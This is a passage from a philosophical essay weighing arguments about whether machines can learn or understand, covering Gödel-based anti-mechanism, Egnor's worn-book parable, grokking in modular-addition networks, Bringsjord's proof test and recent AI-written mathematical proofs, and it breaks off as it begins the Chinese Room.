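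In practice, people settle which function a machine computes by asking what its manufacturer intended. The machine's aboutness is then derived, meaning that people supply it. Nobody built the human brain to compute a specified function. A brain also has limited capacity, makes mistakes and eventually dies, so its physical history, too, fits both plus and countless variants of quus. Ross's argument therefore counts against brains as much as against machines. It doesn't depend on determinism, because a process involving chance would be no more definite.

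Ross accepted what his argument implies about brains, because he concluded that human thinking has an immaterial side. Feser (2013) develops and defends the argument in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*. In a later blog post, he explains that on this view a human being is a single substance with both bodily and non-bodily operations, and that intellectual activity normally needs sensation and imagination, which are bodily. A sceptic can use Ross's argument to deny that machines think, but must then also hold that people think with something more than their brains.

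Wein (2013), in *Purity of Form and Function*, a guest post on a philosophy blog, rejects the argument at the start. He finds Ross's idea of a "pure form" of thinking mysterious and sees no good reason to think logical thinking needs one. A waiter adding up a bill has to get the right total for the meals in front of him, but it is hard to see why he also needs something in him that settles the sum of two numbers too long for anyone to read. Ross's defenders will answer that a valid argument is valid because of its form, and that if people only ever do something that resembles reasoning from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", then Ross's critics have not really reasoned against him either.

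But Kripke's puzzle doesn't give Ross all the support he needs, because Kripke's sceptic does not restrict himself to physical facts. He also points out that no image or feeling the woman had while adding excludes quus. An immaterial act of thought would have to exclude it for every pair of numbers, including pairs she never considered, and calling the act immaterial does not explain how it does so. Kripke's own response appealed to the community that teaches a person to add and corrects her mistakes. If her answers count as additions because she takes part in such a practice, it isn't clear that only a creature with an immaterial mind could take part in one.

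### Gödel sentences

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought a theorem in logic could make an argument like Lewis's conclusive. He published his own argument against mechanism in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* in 1961. Lewisiana.nl's *Notes to 'What Lewis really did to Miracles'* report that he took part in a re-run of the debate in 1969, with Anscombe present, and recalled that nobody defeated him soundly, to some people's disappointment.

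The argument starts with a machine that proves statements of arithmetic by applying fixed rules to fixed axioms. The rules and axioms together make up a formal system, F, which is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so that a claim about what F can prove becomes a claim about numbers. As long as F includes enough basic arithmetic, he could then construct a sentence, G, that is true exactly when F cannot prove it.

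Suppose F proved G. F can check individual proofs, so it could also prove that a proof of G in F exists. But F can prove that G is equivalent to the claim that no such proof exists. F would therefore prove a claim and its denial, which a consistent system never does. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true, because G is true exactly when F cannot prove it.

Lucas argued that a mathematician who follows this reasoning can see that G is true, while the machine cannot prove it, so her mind is not that machine. Since the construction works for every consistent machine that can do enough arithmetic, he concluded that no machine is an adequate model of a mind. The physicist Roger Penrose extended the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He proposed that the physics of the brain includes a process that no computer could carry out,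 but did not infer that the mind is immaterial. Such a process could still be deterministic, because laws can fix an outcome even if no program could calculate it. So the Gödel argument, like Ross's, isn't really an argument from determinism.

The standard reply is that the reasoning above establishes only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, someone must also know that F is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. The mathematician has an advantage over the machine only if she can know that a system capturing all of her own mathematical reasoning is consistent. Nobody has written such a system down, and people are poor judges of their own consistency. In 1902, for example, Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in axioms that Gottlob Frege, a careful logician, had published as basic laws.

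Lucas answered that an inconsistent formal system proves every sentence, including 2 + 2 = 5, whereas people give something up when they discover a contradiction. This is true, but a programmer can write a program that also withdraws one of its claims whenever two of them conflict. Such a program may have contradictory beliefs at some moment without asserting everything, and the same seems true of most people.

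The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a related point with a sentence stating that Lucas cannot consistently assert that very sentence. Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but everyone else can see that it is true and say so. This does not show that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks, or that he knows nothing. Even if the Gödel argument succeeded, it would show only that for each machine there is some truth that a mathematician could know and the machine could not prove. The machine might still know a great deal of arithmetic.

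### Partial emulation

Landgrebe and Smith base their claim that machines will never understand anything on a broader contrast between logic systems and complex systems. A logic system follows strict rules, so mathematics can predict its behaviour almost exactly. On their account, a complex system's behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and averaging it over time loses information. They hold that no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough for engineering. The human mind and body, they argue, form a complex system, while computers are logic systems. They conclude that a computer can emulate a mind only in part, as a weather forecast emulates the weather.

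In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, who works in computer science and philosophy at Smith's university, replies to the book in which Landgrebe and Smith set out this case at length. When they say that mathematics cannot model the brain, they might mean that no method now known will do it, or that no method could. They need the stronger claim, but Rapaport thinks their evidence supports only the weaker one. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof about brains. They allow that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but cite eminent physicists who doubted that there would be a large enough advance. Rapaport points out that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined the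 calculus.

He also questions whether a machine with general intelligence would need a perfect model of the brain. He uses "simulation" for something that produces the same results as the original by any method, and "emulation" for something that also goes through the same steps. Most artificial intelligence researchers want results within the wide range of human ability, and people get by with incomplete models of the world. A self-driving car needs to be at least as safe as a human driver, but it doesn't need to be mathematically certain never to crash. Engineers have built steam engines without being able to model everything that happens inside them.

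The comparison with the weather is the most persuasive part of Landgrebe and Smith's case, because a forecast of rain doesn't make anything wet. But whether the comparison holds depends on what the machine is imitating. If a computer imitates a clerk adding up a column of figures, using the same steps, it produces an actual total, not just a forecast of one. Rapaport argues that imitations of processes that handle information can be real instances of those processes, and that cognition is such a process. Landgrebe and Smith would deny this about understanding, because they think a machine has only patterns of symbols, to which people give a meaning. Rapaport's reply defeats their claim to have shown that intelligent machines are impossible, but it is not evidence that anyone has built a machine that understands.

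### What determinism implies about knowledge

In a deterministic world, the distant past and the laws of nature together fix what everyone believes. If a woman looks out of her window and comes to believe that it is raining, she could have believed otherwise only if the past or the laws had been different.

But it does not follow that she would have believed it whether or not it was raining. The rain affects the light that reaches her eyes, and the light affects her brain and produces her belief. On a dry day the same laws would have led her to believe that it was dry. If her belief depended less on the weather, she would have less claim to know about the rain. Lewis's own example of hearing works in the same way. The man with a cold and the man who hears a bell both have ears and nerves that obey physical laws, but only the second man's experience is caused by a bell.

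Determinism does not guarantee knowledge either. In a deterministic world, a man's horoscope could fix his opinions, and he might sometimes be right by luck. Philosophers disagree about what the woman at the window has that he lacks. Reliabilists say the difference is that a reliable process produced her belief. Others say she must be able to give reasons for it and change her mind if someone exposes a mistake in them. Determinism allows a person or a machine to do this, because an objection can be one of the causes that fix what they believe next.

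Lee (2024), in *Rethinking Human and Machine Intelligence under Determinism*, tries to preserve a difference between people and machines even if determinism is true. He imagines two matching deterministic worlds, one with a woman named Millie who is hesitating over a cup of coffee, and one with a machine that copies her. Each receives a description of what she or it is about to do. Lee holds that the machine would mistake this message for an input it already had rules for, and might stop drinking, while Millie would recognise something new and wonder whether she was living in a simulation. But he stipulates that the machine is this rigid, so the example cannot show that machines must be. And because both worlds are deterministic, determinism cannot explain the difference between Millie and her copy.

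If determinism ruled out knowledge, it would do so for people as well as machines. Physicists have not settled whether the laws of nature are deterministic, though they are under some interpretations of quantum mechanics. If physicists confirmed that the laws are deterministic, it would follow that nobody had ever known anything, and so the physicists would not know their own result. Lewis would have welcomed this absurdity, because he wanted to show that the human mind is not wholly part of nature. A sceptic who agrees with him can consistently say that people know things and machines do not, but must then defend the claim that people have non-physical minds. If the sceptic instead thinks that people are wholly physical, they cannot use determinism against the machine without giving up the claim to know that the machine is deterministic.

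## The worn book: what separates learning from mere change?

Even if physical causes can produce knowledge, most physical changes are not learning. Shoes slowly take the shape of their owner's feet, but nobody thinks the shoes have learned anything. Michael Egnor, the neurosurgeon who holds that only things with minds learn, thinks machine learning is this kind of change. *Can machines really learn?*, his parable about a book, appeared in September 2018 on Mind Matters, a website of the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center. The institute is best known for opposing the theory of evolution.

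### A book that falls open at calculus

In the parable, a teacher writes a reference book on mathematics and leaves the only copy on a table for his students. The binding cracks where they open it most, so the book starts to fall open at the chapters they need, such as calculus. The teacher can also crack the binding at chapters he wants them to read, or ask the bookbinder to use less glue so that the next copy cracks sooner. Egnor says that computers work on the same principle, because repeated use reinforces some outcomes and suppresses others. In his view, only the students have learned, using a book that improved with wear.

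The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit replied two days later in *I Did Warn You* (2018). He wrote that a book only stores information, while a computer processes it. A real computer can compare values and choose its next step based on the result, and some people would also require that it can simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of computation. Shallit added that Egnor had not defined "mind" or "learn", that human learning also works by reinforcement and suppression, and that researchers have studied learning in animals for decades.

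Shallit identified a real difference between books and computers, but he didn't show that it has anything to do with learning. A payroll program compares numbers, follows different steps for different employees and runs on a general-purpose computer, yet it works out tax the same way however long a firm uses it. But the one-weight model that learned to multiply by 3 needed only multiplication and subtraction, and never compared two values or chose between two steps.

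Egnor's argument has a more serious fault. Its main premise is that only things with minds can learn, which is what Shallit disputes. Egnor supplied the missing definitions in two replies. In Mind Matters' *Machines really can learn!*, he compared computers to a baseball glove that he had oiled and worn to bed as a boy, and defined learning as the acquisition of new knowledge. In Mind Matters' *Do either machines—or brains—really learn?*, he added that a mind is the ability to have thoughts, that thoughts are always about something while matter never is, and that knowledge is thought that corresponds to reality. These definitions imply that anything without thoughts cannot learn. But whether a computer could have states that are about something is still open, and neither the book nor the glove is evidence either way.

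Egnor also denies that brains learn. When a person learns, connections in her brain change, but he says that she does the learning, just as she does the walking when her legs move. In his view, crediting the brain with learning commits the mereological fallacy of attributing to a part what is true only of the whole. He may be right about brains, but an engineer can likewise say that a chess program learns by changing its weights, without claiming that the weights themselves learn. Egnor also accepts that human learning requires changes in the brain's connections, so the fact that a machine changes its connections can't show that it isn't learning.

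### Which definitions exclude the book

The division between thin and thick senses of "learning" is rough. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite an earlier review that lists more than 50 definitions.

The usual definition in computer science comes from a 1997 textbook by Tom Mitchell, which Kodelja (2019) quotes in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?* Under this definition, a program learns from experience if its performance at some class of tasks, on some measure, improves with that experience. Suppose the worn book has ten chapters and half its readers want the one on calculus. A new copy that falls open at random gives a reader the right chapter one time in ten, while a worn copy that always falls open at calculus does so half the time. Only the definition's restriction to computer programs excludes the book.

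Psychologists often define learning as a lasting change in behaviour that results from experience. *Learning in Plants* notes that such definitions exclude temporary fluctuations and changes due to development or fatigue. The book's new tendency is lasting and results from what readers did to it. Jan De Houwer and Sean Hughes have widened the definition to cover any system whose behaviour towards a stimulus changes because of regularities in its environment. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer explains that a definition that specifies a mechanism makes different systems hard to compare, because they probably store information by different mechanisms. The book seems to meet the wider definition too, because its readers' habits are a regularity in its environment.

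Lövdén and colleagues propose that a system learns when processing information from its environment changes what it can do and how it reacts to that information. They want to exclude injuries, and a book's cracked spine looks like one, but the crack carries information about readers because its location depends on which pages they choose. It is unclear whether the glue "processes" this information, and Shallit's contrast between storing and processing has the same problem.

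The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a better reason for excluding the book. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he says that one state indicates another if, under normal conditions, it occurs only when the other does. For example, a rat might be in a box where pressing a bar delivers food while a light is on. A state of the rat's visual system already indicates the light, but at first it does not affect whether the rat presses the bar. With training, the state comes to control the rat's behaviour because of what it indicates. Dretske holds that this gives the state the function of indicating the light, which makes it a representation. It can then be wrong, such as when a reflection sets it off.

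Nothing like this happens in the book. The crack at the calculus pages is a sign that people have often opened the book there, but that isn't why the crack makes the book fall open. A crack that someone made by sitting on the book would have the same effect. The crack would also deepen just as much whether or not readers found what they needed, whereas the rat's habit formed because pressing the bar in the light brought food.

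Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's theory fails to combine reliable correlation and function into an account of representation, though he thinks the way it fails points towards a better theory. One worry is that few states in an animal's brain occur only when the thing they stand for is present. But the contrast between the rat and the book doesn't depend on this, because it concerns whether success and failure affect the change.

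D. W. Hamlyn, a philosopher who wrote about education, required more. According to Kodelja, he held that learning must at least involve acquiring knowledge through experience, and that any change in behaviour must result from that knowledge. Hamlyn concluded that conditioning is not learning, so his definition excludes the rat as well as the book. Kodelja replies that almost nobody denies that animals learn, and he places machine learning on the same level as animal learning and the lower forms of human learning. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues are stricter than Hamlyn, since they require a learner to be able to prove its answers are correct. Egnor's definition, like Hamlyn's, uses the thick sense of learning.

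### Why 199 examples can be enough

One version of Samuel's checkers program learned by rote, a simpler method than adjusting coefficients. It stored every board position it met together with its score. Kodelja quotes Samuel as saying that it soon learned to imitate master play in the opening but was always poor in the middle game, where stored positions are much less likely to recur. The worn book has a similar limitation because it can only favour pages that someone has already opened, though it may serve next year's students well if they want the same pages as this year's.

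To do better, a learner needs a rule that covers new cases. Learning theorists have worked out how many examples it takes to trust such a rule. Suppose a program has to learn which mushrooms in a wood are poisonous. It can check ten features, such as a ring on the stalk, and it considers only rules of the form "a mushroom is poisonous if it has all the features on this list". Ten features give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible rules.

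The program receives a number of mushrooms, *m*, that someone has picked at random and labelled correctly, and it chooses a rule that fits them all. The danger is that a bad rule will fit by luck. Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than 5 per cent of the mushrooms in the wood. A bad rule has less than a 0.95 chance of being right about any one random mushroom, so its chance of being right about all of them is less than 0.95 multiplied by itself *m* times. At most 1,024 rules are bad, so the chance that even one of them fits is less than 1,024 × 0.95ᵐ. To keep this chance below 5 per cent, it is enough to have

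m ≥ (ln 1,024 + ln 20) / 0.05 = (6.931 + 2.996) / 0.05 ≈ 198.5

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 20 is 1 divided by the permitted 5 per cent risk. So 199 mushrooms are enough. (The simplified formula slightly overestimates the number needed, which is exactly 194.) With 199, we can be 95 per cent confident that a rule which fits them all is wrong about no more than 5 per cent of the mushrooms in the wood.

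Doubling the number of rules adds only 14 examples. But if the program considered every possible way of sorting the 1,024 combinations of features into poisonous and safe, there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, and the formula would give 14,256 examples, far more than there are combinations. Learning from a few examples depends on considering only some of the rules that could fit them.

The calculation also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the later cases. *A Theory of Machine Learning* objects that defining learning in these terms is circular, because a machine would first have to learn that the assumption holds. This is a fair objection to the definition, but the calculation can still apply to a machine that never checks the assumption. People often fail to check it too. Someone who moves to a new country may eat a poisonous mushroom because it looks just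 like a safe one from home.

### A network that learned to add

Addition modulo 113 uses the numbers from 0 to 112 and then starts again at 0, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest to see whether it has found a rule or only memorised answers.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, were the first to report that a network can learn to solve new examples long after it has memorised the ones it trained on, if training continues. They gave their networks each number as a separate symbol, with no hint that 5 comes after 4. One network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it improved very little on the other half before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to do as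 well on it. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation "grokking". With a more complicated formula, the networks only memorised their examples, even when they had 95 per cent of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, to do addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the sums, about 3,830, with up to 40,000 passes through the set. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the sums outside the training set. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 per cent.

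Shallit's criteria can't distinguish the network before this jump from the network after it. The network ran on the same kind of computer and carried out the same operations throughout, and only its weights changed. Before the jump it was like Samuel's rote learner, but afterward it could answer about 8,900 sums it hadn't been trained on.

The formula for the mushrooms doesn't explain this success. Power and colleagues' networks had about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. If each weight takes 32 bits, the formula gives about 177 million examples, but the table has fewer than 10,000 entries. Researchers had to look inside the network to find out why it generalised.

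### Five dials

Nanda and colleagues found that their network adds by turning, much as the one-wheel adding machine did. Picture a dial with 113 marks. To add 100 and 50, turn the pointer 100 marks and then another 50, and it passes zero and stops at 37. The network has no dial, but for each number it stores the cosine and sine of an angle, which together fix a point on a circle. It then combines the two angles using a rule from school trigonometry:

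cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

A similar rule gives the sine. The network now has the direction in which the pointer would end up. For every possible answer from 0 to 112, it calculates the cosine of the angle between that direction and the answer's position. The cosine is highest, at 1, when the two coincide, and the network picks the answer with the highest score.

One ordinary dial would make it hard to tell neighbouring answers apart, because an answer off by one mark would still score 0.998. The network uses five dials, on which adding 1 moves the pointer by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks. The right answer scores 1 on each dial, for a total of 5 if the dials count equally. An answer one too high scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2.

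To check this explanation, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's output. The network's predictions got much worse when they deleted the part that came from any one of the five dials, but improved when they kept only the parts that came from those five.

The dials also formed more gradually than the test scores suggest. The network memorised the training sums in the first 1,400 passes. The dials developed between then and pass 9,400, while the scores on new sums hardly moved. Those scores jumped over the next few thousand passes, as the network lost its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training and so favours the dials, because they need smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never generalised on this task.

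The jump is therefore not a sign of sudden insight. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced the same delay on purpose with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found the delay even in linear regression, the standard statistical method for fitting a line to data. The dials are better evidence that the network learned something, because they explain how it gets new sums right.

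Researchers have disagreed about the details. Some networks add the two angles, while others average the two points on the circle. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both methods are versions of one strategy, which combines partial clues to narrow down the answer. This is like working out a whole number below 91 from its remainders. If dividing by 7 leaves 3 and dividing by 13 leaves 10, the number must be 10.

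Chance helps determine which dials a network ends up with. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied simpler networks that added modulo 23. Each unit began with a random mixture of frequencies (the different speeds at which a dial can turn), and the frequency with the best start outgrew the rest. Single units gave noisy answers, but the errors cancelled out when the network combined those answers. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that such dials being useful doesn't explain why training finds them, and looks for the explanation in the statistics of the training data.

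The method a network learns also depends on the task. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a network that learns to multiply modulo a prime number turns the multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does, and then adds by rotation. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar periodic features in an image generator that received the numbers as pictures.

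Unlike the adding machine's wheel, the dials in these networks had no designer. Each network's internal states came to control its answers because this reduced its errors. That is similar to how Dretske's rat changed and very different from how the book did.

### What Egnor could still answer

Egnor can't plausibly maintain that computers and worn books change on the same principle unless he makes the principle loose enough to cover the rat too. But he can still say that the network's symbols mean nothing to it. Power and colleagues observed that, if zero is left out, the table for multiplication modulo 97 has the same pattern as the table for addition modulo 96, apart from the names of the symbols. A network that receives only symbols cannot distinguish the two operations. So Egnor could say that people decide whether it is adding or multiplying, and that it has learned nothing about numbers.

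Egnor would probably be right about numbers, but the network may still have learned the pattern the two tables share. Suppose a woman studies a half-filled table of unfamiliar symbols and works out how to complete it. She has learned something, even if she can't say whether she was adding or multiplying. Egnor would agree, because she has thoughts about the table. To deny that the network has learned something too, he would need to show that nothing in it is about the table in the way her thoughts are.

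Egnor returned to this subject in Mind Matters (2020), writing that patterns in computers have no meaning apart from the people who program and use them. Shallit had asked how weather forecasts could be so accurate if the computations behind them had no meaning, and Egnor answered that people collect the data and program the computers. A printed tide table can be accurate without the paper understanding its figures, so the accuracy of forecasts doesn't settle the matter in Shallit's favour.

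But people worked out the figures in a tide table and gave them their meaning. People also gave the network its symbols and its training sums, but not its dials. The network was already using the dials to answer new sums before Nanda and colleagues discovered them, so their role in producing correct answers doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Egnor can reply that having a role is not the same as being about something. Dretske thought that being about something is just having the right kind of role, acquired in the right way.

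## The demand for proof: do machine-learning systems fail a mathematician's test of learning?

The network that learned to add modulo 113 could answer sums it had never seen, but it could not prove that any of its answers was right. *Do Machine-Learning Machines Learn?*, a 2018 paper by Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, Shreya Banerjee and John Hummel, argues that a system in this position has not really learned, and concludes that machine-learning machines do not learn.

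They propose a test that, they say, mathematics teachers have used since Euclid. Their argument does not depend on determinism or consciousness. They also set aside Searle's Chinese Room, which Bringsjord has defended elsewhere, because they think they don't need it.

### The test

The test is for functions that turn one natural number into another. Kodelja quotes its conditions in full. An agent has really learned such a function, *f*, only if the agent

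- understands the formal definition of *f*,
- can produce *f*(x) for every natural number x, and
- can produce a proof that those values are correct.

The words "only if" make these conditions necessary, so an agent that fails any of them has not really learned *f*. An agent that meets all of them might still not have learned it.

An Information Age article repeats the paper's example of a pupil who says she has learned the factorial function, n!. When her parent tests her, she should know that 0! is 1 and that each later n! is n times the factorial before it. Asked for 4!, she should say 24, which she can prove by working up from the definition through 1, 2 and 6. She could never write out every factorial, so the condition about values must mean that she has a method that would in principle give any of them.

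A harder example is a calculus textbook exercise in which students must prove that 4x − 5 tends to 7 as x tends to 3. The paper asks what machine that has learned this function could prove this. To say that 4x − 5 tends to 7 means that it stays as close to 7 as anyone likes if x is close enough to 3. More exactly, for every positive number ε there is a positive number δ such that 4x − 5 is less than ε away from 7 whenever x is less than δ away from 3 but not equal to 3.

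To prove it, take any positive ε and let δ = ε/4. If 0 < |x − 3| < δ, then

|(4x − 5) − 7| = |4x − 12| = 4 × |x − 3| < 4 × δ = ε

For example, keeping x within 0.0025 of 3 keeps the function within 0.01 of 7. A small network could learn the numbers 4 and −5 from examples and then correctly give 7.008 for x = 3.002. It could give a million more values, each closer to 7, but no list of values covers every ε, as the one-line proof does.

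### The argument by cases

The authors combine a proof by contradiction with a proof by cases, which one can reconstruct as follows. Suppose that a neural network has learned some function *f*. If no computer program could calculate *f* for every input, the network will get some values wrong, because a network running on a computer is a program. If some program could, the network may get every value right, but it outputs only numbers, and a number is not a proof. Either way, the network fails one of the conditions for learning, which contradicts the supposition. The authors say that their method works equally well against Bayesian learning and every other current form of machine learning.

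Functions that no program can calculate are a poor way to distinguish machines from people, unless people can calculate them. Bringsjord has argued elsewhere that human minds exceed ordinary computers in this way, but few readers will accept that premise. So the argument depends on the functions that a program can calculate, and for those, the only objection to the network is that it offers no proof.

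### Whether learning requires proof

Toddlers learn to walk, and potters learn how wet the clay should be, without proving anything. The authors can answer that their conditions apply only to mathematics and the other formal sciences, but they do not keep to this restriction. They also say that real learning is absent from machine-written fiction, and Kodelja reports that they looked for it in psychologists' accounts of conditioning, observational learning and even learning from instruction, and did not find it.

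Kodelja thinks the word "real" causes the confusion. Real learning can mean either learning that is not a sham or the highest form of human learning, in which the learner understands and can justify what she has learned. The paper's conditions describe the highest form, so a machine that does not meet them may still be learning, whatever the title suggests.

The standard is too high even for much of mathematics. A nine-year-old who can add any two numbers in columns usually can't prove that the method works, but her teacher would say she has learned it. The authors accuse people who work in artificial intelligence of disregarding the ordinary meaning of "learning", but the teacher is using the word in its ordinary sense. University mathematicians do expect proofs from their students, and the conditions fit those students much better.

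Bringsjord and Govindarajulu later relaxed the demand a little. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2020), written with colleagues, requires a proof or at least a rigorous argument. It allows that neural networks may acquire knowledge of how to do something, but holds that knowing that something is true takes a justification that the learner can express and other people can examine. Its example is a dinner guest who sees a waiter pour sparkling wine from a bottle marked "Louis Roederer". The guest has never heard the name, but he works out that the wine is expensive and French, and concludes that it is Champagne. He is right, but his argument falls short of a proof because France makes other sparkling wines too.

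The 2020 paper also accepts that a computer can acquire knowledge if it reasons by explicit rules of logic, and it invites builders of neural networks to combine their systems with programs that do. Its complaint is that networks give answers without arguments, which was a fair description of most networks in 2018.

### Proofs written by machines

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school pupils six new problems a year and marks their proofs. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind performed at gold-medal level, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's entry and gave it 35 points out of 42. OpenAI claimed the same score, but it had recruited three former medallists as markers.

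*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's entry, describing the model as "a next-word prediction machine" that used no tools. If that is accurate, the model did not rely on a separate logic program for its reasoning. The model gave no answer to the sixth problem. In an interview with Scientific American, Wei and his colleague Sheryl Hsu described this as progress, because language models tend to invent an answer when they don't have one. A student who can tell when she has no proof also comes closer to meeting Bringsjord's standard than one who always writes something down.

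Research-level proofs are harder to mark, since few people may know the field. OpenAI tried the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that specialists set in early 2026, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. One way around this is to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The company Axiom Math has a system that translates a problem into Lean and then searches for a proof. In Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), the company says that five journals have accepted articles containing the system's proofs, though people wrote the articles.

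In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean version of each proof. Lean users write "sorry" in place of an unproved step, and Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry". Mathematicians told Scientific American that the key step in one result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. This makes the result less original, but the test does not require originality.

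### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation that gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service.

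Some of the manuscripts have been checked much more thoroughly than others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI describes the collection as raw research data and concedes that some of the results without a Lean version may contain mistakes. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them, because a sign error had ruined the argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others, according to a Retraction Watch count in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI chose which work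 to release, and Sutherland wants it to publish the problems that the model failed to solve as well.

OpenAI has made larger claims with less support. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Proving this is part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI is withholding it while five physicists decide what to do with it. Until others can read the proof, the announcement is no evidence that the model can prove theorems.

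Even after a Lean check, people still have to check that the definitions in the file are the ones mathematicians intended. Lean confirms only that the conclusion follows from those definitions. Suppose someone types in the definition of a limit and forgets to say that δ must be positive. Then δ can be 0, and since no x is less than 0 away from 3, the definition places no requirement on the function's values near 3. Lean would accept a proof that 4x − 5 tends to 8 as x approaches 3, as well as a proof of the correct limit, 7.

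Researchers have already found a milder mismatch. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, together with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

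The 2018 argument fails despite these doubts. Bringsjord and colleagues claimed that no machine-learning system could supply proofs, so a few sound ones are enough to refute them, and the olympiad's coordinators had marked several in 2025. The problems were new, so the system is unlikely to have copied its answers. Bringsjord and colleagues could still insist that other people must be able to survey a justification, and some of the manuscripts are hard to survey. In ACS Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. But markers could follow the olympiad proofs, and the proof about 4x − 5 fits on one line.

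### Grasping the definition

The one remaining condition is that the learner must understand the definition. A defender of the test can argue that a machine may print a correct proof without understanding what a limit is, just as a pupil may recite a proof she has memorized.

A teacher can catch that pupil by asking for a proof that 10x − 23 tends to 7 as x tends to 3. A pupil who has only memorised the earlier proof will write δ = ε/4 again, which lets the function differ from 7 by up to 2.5ε. One who has followed the reasoning will see that this function is steeper and write δ = ε/10. If a machine makes the same mistake as the first pupil, it fails the test, which supports the paper's claim.

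If the machine gets the new proof right, and the next one, and can also say what would go wrong if δ were allowed to be 0, the teacher has no obvious question left to ask. The authors could still deny that it understands, but they could no longer point to anything it fails to do. That would be awkward, because they chose to measure learning by performance to avoid relying on understanding, an idea they considered murky. To keep denying that the machine has learned, they would need to show that a system could handle the symbols correctly in every case without knowing what they mean. Searle tried to show this with the Chinese Room, the argument they had set aside.

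## The Chinese Room: can following rules amount to understanding?

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) was a response to programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, most people say no, although the story doesn't say. Schank's programs could answer such questions because they stored a description of what usually happens in restaurants.

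Some people claimed that programs like these literally understand the stories and explain how humans understand them. Searle called this position strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for testing theories of the mind.

### Inside the room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside send in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first by their shapes alone. They send in a third batch with rules for choosing which characters to send back. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the characters he returns answers, and the rules a program.

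After a while he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers these just as well. But he knows what the English stories are about, while the Chinese ones are still squiggles to him. He has everything a program could give a computer, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the program would have no understanding of it either, not even the partial understanding he had of German.

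Searle later set out the reasoning in roughly this form:

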